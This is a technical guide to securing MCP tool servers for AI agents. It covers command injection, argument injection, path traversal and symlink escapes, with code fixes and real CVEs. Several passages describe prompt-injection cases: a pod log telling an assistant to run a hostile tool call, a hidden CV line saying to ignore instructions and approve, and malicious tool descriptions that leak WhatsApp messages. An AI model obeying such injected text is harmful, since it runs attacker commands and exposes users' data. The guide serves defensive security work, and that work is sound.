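# Preventing exploitable flaws in the tool servers that AI agents use: secure coding, code scanning and runtime defences

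## How AI agents call tools and how hostile text reaches them

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act as well as write. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or query a database by itself. When that text takes the form of a tool request, another program, called a tool server, does the work and returns the result. A tool server offers one or more tools, such as reading files, fetching web pages or running commands.

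AI agents usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) reported in *Unsafe by Flow* that there were nearly 60,000 MCP servers sixteen months later. In July 2026 the project that maintains the standard reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tool use is older than MCP, and Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, note that many of the same flaws occur in tools that don't use MCP.

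Most of the flaws in tool servers are ordinary programming mistakes that long predate language models. They matter more here because a model writes the inputs, and strangers can influence what it writes.

### One tool call from end to end

The Model Context Protocol's own *Architecture overview* distinguishes three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A client is the part of the host that maintains the connection to one server. The server may run on the user's own machine or on a remote one. A local server exchanges messages with the client through standard input and output ("stdio"), and a remote server does so over HTTP.

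Suppose a developer writes a small server for a folder of notes. Before the user has asked for anything, the host sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool:

```json
{
  "name": "count_lines",
  "description": "Count the lines in one of the user's notes",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "note": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["note"]
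  }
}
```

The host collects such definitions from every connected server and gives them to the model. The user then asks how long the shopping list is. The model picks `count_lines` based on its description and writes the argument, `"note": "shopping.txt"`. The host forwards the tool's name and the argument to the right server in a `tools/call` message. The server runs a function, called the tool's handler, with that argument and returns the output to the host, which adds it to the conversation. The model reads the output and may then call another tool.

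The handler might look like this, with the notes folder as the server's working directory:

```python
def count_lines(note):
    command = "wc -l " + note
    return subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True, text=True)
```

The model never sees these lines. It sees only the tool's name, description and input schema, none of which shows that the file name ends up in a shell command. A shell is the program that interprets typed command lines, and it gives some characters a special meaning. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a desktop computer. Bytebot's file-writing tool placed the destination path, unchecked, in a shell command with administrator rights, and the tool's description did not indicate this. The paper points out that MCP standardises the form of a call but does not enforce any match between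 the advertised behaviour and the code behind it.

The schema doesn't help much either. It can reject a number where the tool expects text, but a hostile file name is also text. Hou and colleagues use an example based on CVE-2025-65513 (a CVE is the public identifier of one disclosed flaw) in which the flaw remained even though the schema required a well-formed web address and the code checked for private network addresses.

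### Two routes for an outsider

An outsider who wants to control the value of `note` can send it directly to the server. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from a maker of security-testing software, stresses that an MCP server exposed by a website, like any other web interface, accepts requests from any client able to send them. The attacker can therefore write the `tools/call` message by hand, without going through the model. Someone who types into a public chat assistant has a weaker form of this control. A local server on stdio is harder to reach because only the host is connected to it, and Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends stdio for local servers partly for that reason. A local server that listens on an HTTP port may be open to other programs on the machine, and sometimes to scripts in web pages.

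The second route, indirect prompt injection, doesn't require the attacker to have access to the server or the chat. The attacker writes an instruction where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, a code repository, an email or a log file. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow it.

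SQL injection is a similar problem, in which input from a web form becomes part of a database query. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep instructions and data separate so that the database never interprets the data as an instruction. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model does not distinguish internally between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training and filtering can make attacks rarer, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate them.

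A case from July 2025 combines the two kinds of injection. Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines, in units called pods, and mcp-server-kubernetes lets an agent manage it. In a demonstration included in OSV's advisory *GHSA-gjv4-ghm7-q58q* (2025), a pod wrote a message addressed to the AI assistant into its own log. The user asked only to see the log, but the model followed the message and called a second tool, which changes how many copies of a program are running. The call included an argument that contained shell characters. The tool's handler built a shell command by pasting its arguments together, much as `count_lines` does, so the extra command in the argument ran on the machine that hosted the server.

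The attack needed both the flawed handler and the message in the log. The handler's flaw was harmless while every argument was a sensible name, and the message could run a command only through a handler that would pass that command to a shell. Another tool on the same server had a comparable flaw later that year. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-66404 Detail* (2025), lists both direct command injection and indirect prompt injection as ways to exploit it.

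A handler has to treat arguments that the model wrote as untrusted input. The model sometimes catches suspicious values, but the handler can't rely on it to do so. Sun and colleagues report that agents may rewrite openly malicious arguments, but their testing system reworded its prompts until the agent complied, and it confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws this way. David C advises planning for the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

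This applies even to arguments that look like internal bookkeeping. The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, handles each request independently, without sessions. A server that must keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier, which the model includes in later calls as an ordinary argument. Anyone who guesses or steals the identifier can send it too, so the official guidance forbids servers to accept it as proof of who is calling.

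### Source, guard, sink and the four main flaws

Security analysts describe a flaw like the one in `count_lines` as a path through the code from a source to a sink. The source is where untrusted input enters, here the parameter `note`. The sink is a call that does harm if untrusted input controls it, here the call that starts a shell. A guard is a check or conversion between the two that should make the value safe, and `count_lines` has none.

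Four types of flaw recur throughout the subject. Each has a number in the CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

- Command injection (CWE-78) lets input reach a shell as extra commands. If `note` is `shopping.txt; date`, the server counts the lines and then also prints the date, because a semicolon separates commands. This type makes up about half of one sample of disclosed MCP flaws.
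- Argument injection (CWE-88) needs no shell. Suppose the developer starts `wc` directly and passes `note` as a separate item. The value `--version` still makes `wc` print its version number, since the program takes the supposed file name for one of its own options.
- Path traversal (CWE-22) lets a file path lead outside the permitted folder. The value `../diary.txt` counts the lines of a diary one level above the notes.
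- Server-side request forgery, or SSRF (CWE-918), lets an outsider choose which address the server contacts. A page-fetching tool on an office network might be told to fetch the status page of the office printer, which nobody outside the building can open.

A different program with a confusingly similar name, mcp-kubernetes-server, had switches meant to block commands that write or delete, but they could be bypassed. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025) explains that the server classified each command by its first word alone, so a command that began by reading something and went on to delete something passed.

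It is less obvious what counts as a flaw when a tool is meant to run commands. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose stated job is to execute arbitrary commands, because they consider this expected behaviour. The tool behind CVE-2025-66404 comes close to that description, since it exists to run commands inside a pod. It still received a CVE, because it passed commands as text to a shell without checking them, and the maintainers changed it.

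### What the protocol leaves to implementers

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tools, states that servers "MUST" validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It does not define a safe file name or a safe address, which depend on what the tool is for. No message in the protocol proves that a handler has checked anything, so a server with no guards can still exchange valid MCP messages. The specification's overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

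Human approval is less strictly required. According to the tools page, a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which in standards language is a strong recommendation. The overview says hosts "must" get explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the word is in lower case, and the same page gives such words their formal meaning only in capitals.

Authentication is optional too. According to WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, HTTP servers should implement the protocol's authorization scheme under the July version, while stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), written in May about the previous version, the US National Security Agency (NSA) complained that many implementations omit authentication entirely and that many keep little or no record of what their tools did. The July revision tightened several details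 of authorization but did not make it compulsory. It also removed sessions, so developers' own code now has to check on every call that the caller owns the basket or workflow that the identifier names.

The operator is also responsible for permissions. A local server runs with the same privileges as the host unless someone restricts it, so a hijacked `count_lines` could do almost anything the user's own programs can do.

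### Honest and malicious servers

In all the cases so far, the developer meant well. Hou and colleagues assume the same in their threat model, where the host, client and server all come from non-malicious parties and the attacker works only through crafted inputs or outside content that the server fetches. With a malicious server, by contrast, the server's author is the attacker, and the harm need not involve any programming mistake.

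Hostile text may reach the model without a tool call, because the host shows the model every tool description and a description can contain instructions. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) warned that a server could use a description to tell the model to copy any code it sees to an attacker. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a host that already used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's descriptions steered the host into exposing the user's messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use. Better input checks in the WhatsApp server would not obviously have helped, since the request came through the user's own host.

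The defences therefore divide by the kind of server as well as by when they act.

| Measure | When it acts | Honest server with a flaw | Malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe code and guards in the handler | Before deployment | Removes the flaw | No help, since the attacker writes the code |
| Scanning code for paths from source to sink | Before deployment | Finds missing guards | Can miss hostile descriptions |
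| Checking the publisher and reviewing tool descriptions | Before deployment, and again after changes | Little help | A main defence |
| Sandbox and narrow permissions | At runtime | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| User approval or a policy check on each call | At runtime | Stops some harmful calls | Stops some harmful calls |

A guard also executes while the server runs, but it belongs with the early measures because the developer writes it before release and everyone who installs the server gets it. A runtime defence comes from whoever operates the host or the server, and it can work even if the handler is flawed. As an example, the Agentic AI Foundation cites a GitHub setup in which the MCP server can only read, a separate job with its own permission controls performs any writes, and a gateway limits which tools the agent can see.

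The Kubernetes case shows why an operator might want both. Version 2.5.0 of the server fixed the command injection, so a hostile log message can no longer use that flaw to run commands. But the message can still contain instructions for the model to shut down every copy of a working program. The resulting tool call would have valid arguments, so the handler could not detect that the user only wanted to read a log. An operator can prevent the shutdown without relying on the handler by not giving the agent permission to change running programs.

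## Running other programs without exposing a shell

Many handlers start another program. A server that answers questions about a code repository may run `git`, and one that looks up JavaScript packages may run `npm`, the usual package manager for that language. The quickest way to write such a handler is to paste the argument into a command string and pass the string to a shell, as `count_lines` does. Avoiding the shell is usually easy and often takes no more code. The argument may still be unsafe, though, because the program that receives it may interpret it too.

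### What a shell does with a string

On Linux and macOS, a program receives its command line as a list of strings, one for its own name and one for each argument. A shell builds these lists from a typed line by splitting it into words at the spaces and acting on special characters. A semicolon or a line break separates commands, a vertical bar passes one program's output to the next, and `>` writes output to a file. `$(...)` runs the commands inside the parentheses and inserts their output into the line.

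All of this happens before the intended program starts. The shell gets one string, and nothing in it marks which characters the developer wrote and which came from the model.

Snyk's *Exploiting MCP Servers Vulnerable to Command Injection*, a tutorial from a maker of code-scanning software, demonstrates the problem with a small server that looks up npm packages. Reduced to its core, the handler is this:

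```js
function getNpmPackageInfo(packageName) {
  return execSync(`npm view ${packageName}`, { encoding: "utf-8" });
}
```

`execSync` starts a shell and gives it the finished string. When a user of the AI code editor Cursor asks for the last release date of the package nodemon, the model calls the tool with `nodemon`, and the shell runs `npm view nodemon`. The tutorial then asks about a library named `react; touch /tmp/hi`. The shell receives

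```
npm view react; touch /tmp/hi
```

and runs two commands. The first prints information about React. The second creates an empty file named `hi`, which is harmless, but any other command would have run just as readily and with the same permissions as the server. On a developer's laptop those permissions often extend to API keys and other credentials. In the demonstration the strange package name comes from the user's own prompt, but Snyk notes that an attacker could plant it by other means, such as a poisoned file of rules for Cursor.

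### Rewriting the npm handler

The first repair is to pass the program and its arguments separately. Snyk's *Building Secure MCP Servers* replaces the string with a call to `execFile`:

```js
execFile("npm", ["view", packageName], { encoding: "utf-8" }, callback);
```

Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser. According to its manual page *Child process*, `exec` and `execSync` start a shell, while `execFile` starts the named program directly unless the developer turns on the `shell` option. Without a shell to interpret the semicolon, `npm` receives `react; touch /tmp/hi` as a single, invalid package name and reports an error.

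The same call in Python takes a list:

```python
subprocess.run(["npm", "view", package_name], shell=False)
```

Here `shell=False` is only a reminder, since it is the default. According to Python's manual, the `subprocess` library starts a shell only if the caller asks for one, so special characters can pass safely to the other program. Both languages have an exception on Windows, which affects `npm`.

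The second repair is to restrict the name to an allowed pattern. Snyk recommends checking it against npm's naming rules. A fairly strict version could look like this:

```js
const NAME = /^(@[a-z0-9][a-z0-9._-]*\/)?[a-z0-9][a-z0-9._-]*$/;
if (!NAME.test(packageName)) throw new Error("Not a package name");
```

The pattern accepts lower-case letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens, with an optional publisher's prefix such as `@babel/`. Each part must begin with a letter or a digit. The `^` at the start and the `$` at the end force the whole value to match. Without them, `react; touch /tmp/hi` would pass because it contains the valid name `react`. The pattern rejects a few old packages with capital letters in their names, but a developer who needs them can widen it.

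The best option is to start no other program. `npm view` gets its information from the npm registry, a web service, so the handler can request it directly, without a shell or command line. The package name becomes part of the URL, where a slash or question mark has a special meaning, so the handler still needs to check the name against the pattern or URL-encode it properly.

Developers miss this option surprisingly often. *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a flaw in the Framelink Figma server, which gives coding assistants access to designs made in Figma and had over 600,000 downloads. One of its functions built a shell command for `curl`, a command-line program that fetches web pages, and put the address in double quotes. Double quotes keep a shell from splitting text at the spaces, but the shell still expands `$(...)` inside them. A crafted file identifier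 could therefore run a command on the user's machine (CVE-2025-53967), and an attacker could get the assistant to supply one by writing instructions in a Figma design or comment. JavaScript has a built-in function that fetches web pages without using a shell.

The file-writing tool in bytebot, `computer_write_file`, has a similar but more dangerous flaw. It receives the file's contents in Base64, which encodes any data as letters, digits and a few harmless symbols, but it receives the path as plain text. Sun and colleagues traced that path into shell commands that began with `sudo`, which runs a command as root, the administrator account. A path containing the right special characters could therefore end the intended command and start another as root. NVD's *CVE-2026-30631 Detail* (2026), published on 21 July, classifies the flaw as command injection.

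Both Node.js and Python can write a file without starting another program. The server process would then need permission to write to the destination, which is perhaps why bytebot's developers used `sudo`. Giving the server's account access to the folders it needs would have been safer than building root commands from a caller's text.

### When an argument becomes an option

Passing arguments separately does not prevent argument injection, because programs conventionally treat an argument that begins with a dash as an option. The pattern above rejects such values only because it restricts the first character. Without that rule, a caller could inject `--version` as an option through the npm handler, as with `count_lines`. The MCP project's own code had a flaw of this type.

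The project publishes mcp-server-git as a reference implementation, which other developers take as a model. The server's `git_diff` tool shows how a repository differs from a branch or commit that the caller names. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, written by a company that sells security software for AI agents, quotes the vulnerable line:

```python
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
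```

The library behind `repo.git` starts `git` without a shell, using a list of arguments, as every guide recommends, and `target` is one item in the list. But `git diff` has an option, `--output`, that writes the comparison to a file. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), a caller who supplied `--output=` and a path as the `target` could overwrite files. Cyata found that the comparison was empty in most cases, so a tool meant for reading would erase the file's contents. The `git_checkout` tool also passed its argument to `git` unchecked.

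Cyata reported the flaw to Anthropic on 6 July 2025, and the fix came on 17 December. The public records disagree on the flaw's severity and on which version fixes it. MITRE's record of CVE-2025-68144 (2025), the official CVE entry, rates the severity as medium, at 6.3 out of 10, while GitLab rates it as high, at 7.1, on an older version of the same scale. MITRE's entry also lists the fixed version as 2025.12.17, which had not yet been released. GitLab's later text and Cyata both give 2025.12.18, so that is the version to install.

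The repaired code, which the server directory Glama reproduces on its page for *git_diff*, adds two checks:

```python
if target.startswith("-"):
    raise BadName(f"Invalid target: '{target}'")
repo.rev_parse(target)
```

The second check uses Git to confirm that the value names a branch, commit or similar object, and raises an error if it doesn't. This would normally reject `--output=...`, which isn't the name of anything. The first check is still needed, according to a comment in the code, because someone who can tamper with the repository's files might create a branch whose name begins with a dash. That name would pass the second check but still act as an option.

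In September 2026, nine months after the fix, OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026) recorded the same flaw in an unrelated server with a nearly identical name. Three of the server's tools, `git_log`, `git_diff` and `git_show`, accepted refs that began with a dash, so the same `--output` option could write files outside the repository.

Argument injection can do worse than overwrite a file. The article *end of options* (2026) points out that Git, the similar program Mercurial and the remote-login program `ssh` all have documented options that run a command of the caller's choice. An attacker who can inject one of these options can run commands, as in command injection, but without a shell. A 2019 flaw in `docker build`, a command that packages software into containers, worked this way. The code was written in Go and passed arguments as a list without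 using a shell, but `git fetch` treated part of a web address as an option naming a program to run.

### The double dash and its limits

Most Unix programs treat the argument `--` as the end of the options and take everything after it literally, so `rm -- -f` deletes a file called `-f`. A handler that always puts `--` before untrusted values therefore prevents many programs from reading those values as options.

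It doesn't work for the values that matter most in Git. Git already used `--` to separate revisions (branches, commits and so on) from file paths, as in `git log main -- README.md`. The revision comes before the marker, so Git may still read it as an option. Git's manual offers another marker for this, `--end-of-options`, and the fully guarded form needs both:

```
git log --end-of-options "$rev" -- "$path"
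```

Git commands gained support for `--end-of-options` at different times. According to *end of options*, Git introduced it in version 2.24.0, in November 2019, but `git rev-parse` rejected it until 2.30.0 and `git checkout` until 2.43.1, in February 2024. `git_checkout` was one of the two vulnerable tools in the reference server. A fix that relied on `--end-of-options` would have failed on older versions of Git, whereas rejecting values that start with a dash works on every version.

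Developers of package managers have mostly come to the same conclusion. *end of options* examined nineteen package managers in July 2026. Seventeen start the `git` program by default, and only one of those, Go's, uses `--end-of-options`. Go had added a plain `--` before repository addresses in 2019, but this proved insufficient in January 2026. Developers of the PHP package manager Composer called `--end-of-options` the correct fix for one of its flaws, but Composer still supported versions of Git that lack it, so it rejects branch names with a leading dash instead. Developers added most of the guards in the survey only after someone reported a vulnerability, which is understandable because code without a guard looks correct and works until a value begins with a dash.

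Refusing values that start with a dash also blocks legitimate ones, such as the text `-1` in a search of a commit history. Many programs let the developer attach the value to its option with an equals sign, as `git_diff` does with `--unified=`. The program then treats whatever follows the equals sign as that option's value, even if it starts with a dash. Git's manual recommends this form for scripts.

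A library that does the work inside the server's own process avoids the problem, because there is no argument list. Examples for Git include libgit2, dulwich and go-git. How a library works is worth checking, however, because the one in the reference server looks like an ordinary Python interface but still starts the `git` program. Even go-git starts `git` for one kind of address, and its only published argument injection flaw was in that part. The drawback of a library that never starts `git` is that its maintainers have to copy every relevant security fix from Git itself. *end of options* accepts this drawback, arguing that installing patches is easier than remembering a check at every call.

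### Escaping and lists of forbidden strings

Some handlers need a shell, for example to run an existing script that depends on one. The remaining defence is then to escape the value, so that the shell treats its special characters as ordinary text. Snyk recommends escaping only in this situation, and with a tested library such as shell-quote.

Python's escaping function is `shlex.quote`. *PEP 787* (Humrich and Coghlan, 2025), a proposal to change the language, explains that the function treats letters, digits, the underscore and the characters `@%+=:,./-` as safe. If a value contains any other character, the function puts the whole value in quotation marks, with special handling for quotation marks inside it. In the proposal's demonstration, a script quotes `; pwd` with the function and passes it to the `echo` command, which prints `; pwd` as text. Without the quoting, the shell would have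 run `pwd`.

The method depends on the quoting rules of Unix shells. When Humrich and Coghlan ran the same script with the Windows shell `cmd.exe`, a slightly different value got past the escaping and the shell ran part of it as a command. Escaping also does not stop a program from reading a value as an option. `shlex.quote` treats the dash, equals sign and slash as safe characters, so it returns `--output=/home/user/notes.txt` unchanged.

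Some developers search for dangerous strings and reject any value that contains one. This approach fails more often than the others because the developer has to anticipate every dangerous string. A handler that forbids semicolons may overlook line breaks, which also separate commands. Git accepts any unambiguous abbreviation of a long option, so a filter that looks for `--amend` misses `git commit --amen`, which does the same thing. Filters on whole commands also fail, as happened with the Kubernetes server that checked commands by their first word. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) records another case, in which the checks on file-writing commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overlooked one combination of two common text tools.

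With an allowlist, the developer specifies the few values that the tool needs, so a forgotten case blocks a legitimate user rather than letting an attacker in. Allowlists suit package names, branch names and identifiers, which have a known form, but are useless for commit messages, which may contain any character. For free text, the developer has to rely on putting the option and the text together in one separate argument, such as `--message=` followed by the text.

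### Batch files on Windows

On Windows, passing arguments as a list does not always prevent a shell from running. Batch files, whose names end in `.bat` or `.cmd`, are scripts that need `cmd.exe` to run. Eryk Sun explains in *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as if shell=True* that Windows itself starts `cmd.exe` whenever a program asks it to run a batch file. The shell then parses the arguments, even though the developer never requested it.

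abigail (2018), a user of Python's bug tracker, demonstrated the effect with a list of five strings. They were the name of the program followed by `foo`, `&&`, `echo` and `%PROGRAMFILES%`. An ordinary program received all five unchanged. A batch file received only its own name and `foo`. The shell took `&&` as the start of a new command, ran `echo`, and printed the location of the Program Files folder.

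This undoes the repair of the npm handler on Windows, where `npm` is a batch file called `npm.cmd`. Node.js deals with the danger by refusing to launch such files with `execFile`, as its manual states. In *Error: spawnSync npm.cmd EINVAL*, a developer called hyrious describes how developers tend to respond to the failed call by adding `shell: true`, which makes the program work again. In that mode, Node.js joins the arguments into one string without escaping them, much as the original handler did. The code still looks safe to anyone who skims it, because it contains a list of separate arguments. Since version 24, Node.js has printed a warning when code combines such a list with `shell: true`. Hyrious complained about the warning because the commands in question were fixed text that no outsider could influence.

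Python runs the batch file and leaves the caller to deal with the risk. Its manual suggests that developers who must pass untrusted arguments to a batch file consider `shell=True`, so that Python can escape the special characters. This advice is odd, because Eryk Sun judged that starting a batch file directly and using `shell=True` carry the same risks. It is safer not to pass free text to a batch file. A package name that fits the strict pattern contains nothing that `cmd.exe` would interpret, and a direct request to the npm registry works the same way on every system.

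### Making the safe form the easy one

People keep writing the unsafe version partly because it is easier to read. `f"cat {myfile} --flag {value}"` looks like the command someone would type, while the equivalent list is full of quotation marks and commas. Template strings, introduced in Python 3.14, could make a safe version just as readable. An ordinary formatted string, marked with an `f`, merges the values into the text immediately, so a library that receives it can't tell which parts were inserted. A template string, marked with a `t`, keeps the fixed text and the inserted values separate, as parameterised queries do for a database, so a library can treat them differently.

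Humrich and Coghlan proposed in April 2025 that Python's `subprocess` functions should accept template strings. A call such as

```python
subprocess.run(t"cat {myfile} --flag {value}")
```

would have the same effect as a call with the list `["cat", myfile, "--flag", value]`. Internally, Python would escape each inserted value, join the pieces, and then split the result into a list. If the developer asked for a shell, Python would stop after the escaping and pass on the string, which would be safe on Unix systems but not with the Windows shells.

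None of this is in the language yet. Early discussions raised the possibility that template strings could offer the convenience of a shell, even for complicated commands, without using the system's shell. Humrich and Coghlan therefore deferred the proposal to experiment, and planned a new draft for Python 3.15. In August 2026 the proposal was still deferred and missing from that version's release candidates, according to the page for a small package named shellsafe on PyPI, Python's package index. The package lets developers use the template form in the meantime.

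People also disagree about whether the proposal would help much. One participant in the public discussion of *PEP 787* thought that adding template strings to the existing functions probably wouldn't make code safer, and preferred new functions that accept only template strings. The objection seems right. The existing functions would have to keep accepting ordinary strings, so the safe call and the dangerous one would differ by a single letter, and with `shell=True` both would run without an error. Template strings also wouldn't prevent argument injection. A value that begins with a dash would become an item in the argument list, but `cat` would still treat it as an option.

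### Tools whose purpose is to run commands

Everything so far assumes that the tool is meant to do something narrower than run commands. The behaviour of Bytebot's file-writing tool counted as a flaw because the tool was meant only to write files. If a tool called `run_command` runs a hostile command, it is working as designed, so Sun and colleagues left such tools out of their count.

No check on the input can make a tool safe if its whole argument is supposed to be a command. The command that deletes a folder of temporary files and the command that deletes a year of photographs may differ only in the folder name, and the handler cannot determine which one the user wanted. Escaping doesn't help either, because the tool is meant to run the argument as a command. The developer and the operator can only narrow the tool, remove it or confine it.

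The developer can limit what the model can run by replacing the general tool with a few specific ones, such as `run_tests` or `show_log`. Each tool's handler fixes the program and its options, and the model supplies at most a value of a known form. A list of permitted programs may require less work, but it restricts the model much less. If the list includes `git` or `ssh` and the model can choose the options, it can use documented options to run other commands. A second tool that writes files can also change what a permitted program does, even when the command filter works as intended.

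Removing a tool is sometimes better than securing it, even if the tool doesn't run commands. The reference Git server once had a `git_init` tool that could create a repository in any folder the server could reach. The maintainers removed it in version 2025.9.25 instead of adding a path check because, as GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* explains, the server is meant to work with existing repositories. Users lost little from the removal, which also spared the maintainers from having to maintain a check.

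A coding agent that has to build and test arbitrary projects needs a general command tool, and a host has to run a command from its settings to start each local server. Such commands need to be confined, usually in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. Bytebot had some of this protection because it was designed to run inside a Docker container, so the flaw in its file-writing tool gave an attacker root access to the container rather than to the whole machine.

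## Checking file paths, web addresses and queries

A handler that never starts another program can still do harm if it opens files, fetches web pages or queries databases, because a hostile value can make it use the wrong file, machine or rows. A simple pattern is enough to check package names, but paths and web addresses are harder because many spellings lead to the same place, and the text often doesn't show where that is. The handler has to work out where a path or address leads before deciding whether to accept it.

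### Keeping a path inside its folder

Suppose the notes server gains a tool that returns the text of a note. Its handler should join the name to the permitted folder, resolve the result to a real location, test that the location lies inside the folder, and only then open the file:

```python
ROOT = Path("/home/user/notes").resolve()

def read_note(name):
    path = (ROOT / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(ROOT):
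        raise ValueError("Outside the notes folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

`resolve()` works out every `..` and replaces symbolic links with their targets. A symbolic link, or symlink, is a folder entry that redirects to another path. `is_relative_to()` compares the two paths one file or folder name at a time.

Leaving out a step lets a specific kind of attack through. Without the call to `resolve()` on the joined path, `../diary.txt` becomes `/home/user/notes/../diary.txt`, which passes the test because it starts with the right components. The operating system then follows the `..` and opens `/home/user/diary.txt`. Some functions, such as `path.resolve` in Node.js, remove `..` by editing the text, so they stop `../diary.txt` but not a symlink in the notes folder that points to the user's private keys. If the handler compares the paths as plain strings, `../notes_private/tax.txt`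 gets through, because `/home/user/notes_private` begins with the same characters as `/home/user/notes`.

Joining the name to the folder doesn't confine the path to that folder either. If `name` is `/etc/passwd`, Python drops the folder and returns `/etc/passwd`, and only the containment test rejects it.

Some developers check a file path only by searching it for `..`. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* lists what simple string checks miss, including URL encoding, variant Unicode forms and the different separators that operating systems use. For example, `%2e%2e%2f` is `../` in URL encoding and contains no dots until later code decodes it.

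### Two escapes from the reference filesystem server

The MCP project's reference filesystem server lets an agent read and write files, but only in folders that the user lists at startup. In *EscapeRoute*, an analysis for the security-testing company Cymulate, Beber found two ways to bypass this restriction.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, came from the string comparison. Beber permitted only `/private/tmp/allow_dir` and then asked Claude to list `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. The server checked the path with `startsWith`, so it returned the contents. An attacker could reach only paths that began with the same characters as the permitted one, but people often keep a `project` folder next to a `project-backup`.

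The symlink flaw, CVE-2025-53109, had no such limit. The server did resolve symlinks and test the target, but its error handling undid the test. In simplified form:

```js
try {
  const target = await fs.realpath(requested);
  if (!allowed(target)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return target;
} catch {
  // Perhaps the file is new: test its folder instead
  const folder = await fs.realpath(path.dirname(requested));
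  if (!allowed(folder)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return requested;
}
```

Suppose the requested path is a link to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that controls who may run commands as administrator. The test fails and the code throws an error, as it should. But the `catch` block, which the developers wrote for files that don't exist yet, catches this error too. The block tests the folder containing the link. That folder is permitted, so the block returns the link's own path, and the server opens the link and reads the forbidden file. The block should have applied this folder test only after a "no such file" error.

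Someone has to create the symlink first. In Beber's demonstration, a user with few privileges created it with an ordinary command, and Claude, running for a more privileged user on the same machine, read the link's target. Symlinks can also arrive in a downloaded code repository. Beber then used a link to write into the macOS folder that lists programs to start at login, so the flaw could be used to run code as well as read files. During the tests, Claude's output described its access to a folder outside its permitted list as a possible security vulnerability, but the server had already granted the access.

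Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and the patch came out on 1 July. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) both list 2025.7.01 as a fixed version.

### When the file changes after the check

Even a correct check only shows where a path led when the check ran. An attacker who can change the folder could replace the file with a symlink after the check but before the server opens the file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

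Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*, an analysis of the filesystem server's patch, found this race in the functions that write files. The patched server creates new files with the `wx` flag, which makes the operation fail if anything of that name exists, including a symlink. To change an existing file, it writes the new text to a temporary file and then renames that file over the old one. Renaming replaces a symlink instead of following it.

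These measures protect only the last component of the path. If an attacker replaces a folder higher up with a link, the operating system still follows the link. AgentKit Works' *Why does the official MCP filesystem server keep breaking on Windows?* (2026), a vendor's help page, lists an incomplete fix for parent-folder swaps among the issues still open in November.

In a paper from IBM Research, Da Silva and co-authors blamed operating systems' file interfaces, which give programmers no simple, portable way to do some important tasks safely. Checking a path and opening the file are separate requests, and the system looks up the path again for each. Some newer interfaces combine the two. On Linux, a program can use `openat2` to open a path relative to a folder and have the system refuse any path that leads out of that folder. Go's `os.Root` does much the same on several systems.

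On a laptop with one user, exploiting the race requires a hostile program that is already running or another tool that can create links at the right moment. For most local servers, a missing `resolve()` is a greater risk. A server that many people share should use the combined interfaces where it can.

### The Git server's repository restriction

The reference Git server's `--repository` option is meant to restrict the server to one repository. This restriction has failed three times, each time through a route that the existing checks didn't cover.

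In the first failure, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server never compared the `repo_path` argument in a tool call with the repository the user had configured. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes the December 2025 fix, which resolves both paths, follows symlinks and checks that the requested path is inside the configured repository before running any Git operation.

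The tool `git_add` takes a second set of paths, which name the files to include in the next commit. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) explains that the tool accepted `../` in these paths, so an agent could add a private file from outside the repository and then publish it with a commit and a push. The `git` program refuses such files, but the tool used a library function that didn't check for them. Version 2026.1.14 fixed this.

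The third route got past a containment test that worked correctly. A repository normally keeps its history in a folder called `.git`, but Git also accepts a text file of that name containing the real folder's location, as it does for submodules. An attacker could put such a file in a folder inside the permitted repository and point it at another repository. A tool call that named this folder passed the test, because the folder was inside the permitted repository and involved no symlink. Git then read the file and worked on the other repository. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that tool calls could read and change that repository, and that version 2026.10.28, released with the advisory on 28 October, fixed the flaw.

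`resolve()` follows only redirections that the operating system performs, not pointers that a program reads from its own files. A handler can cover this case by running `git rev-parse --absolute-git-dir` to find the folder Git will use, then checking that folder too. rulestack also mentions a related advisory about a regression in the filesystem server, where something that once worked had broken again. Developers can guard against regressions by keeping an automated test for every known escape.

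### Why tests for private addresses fail

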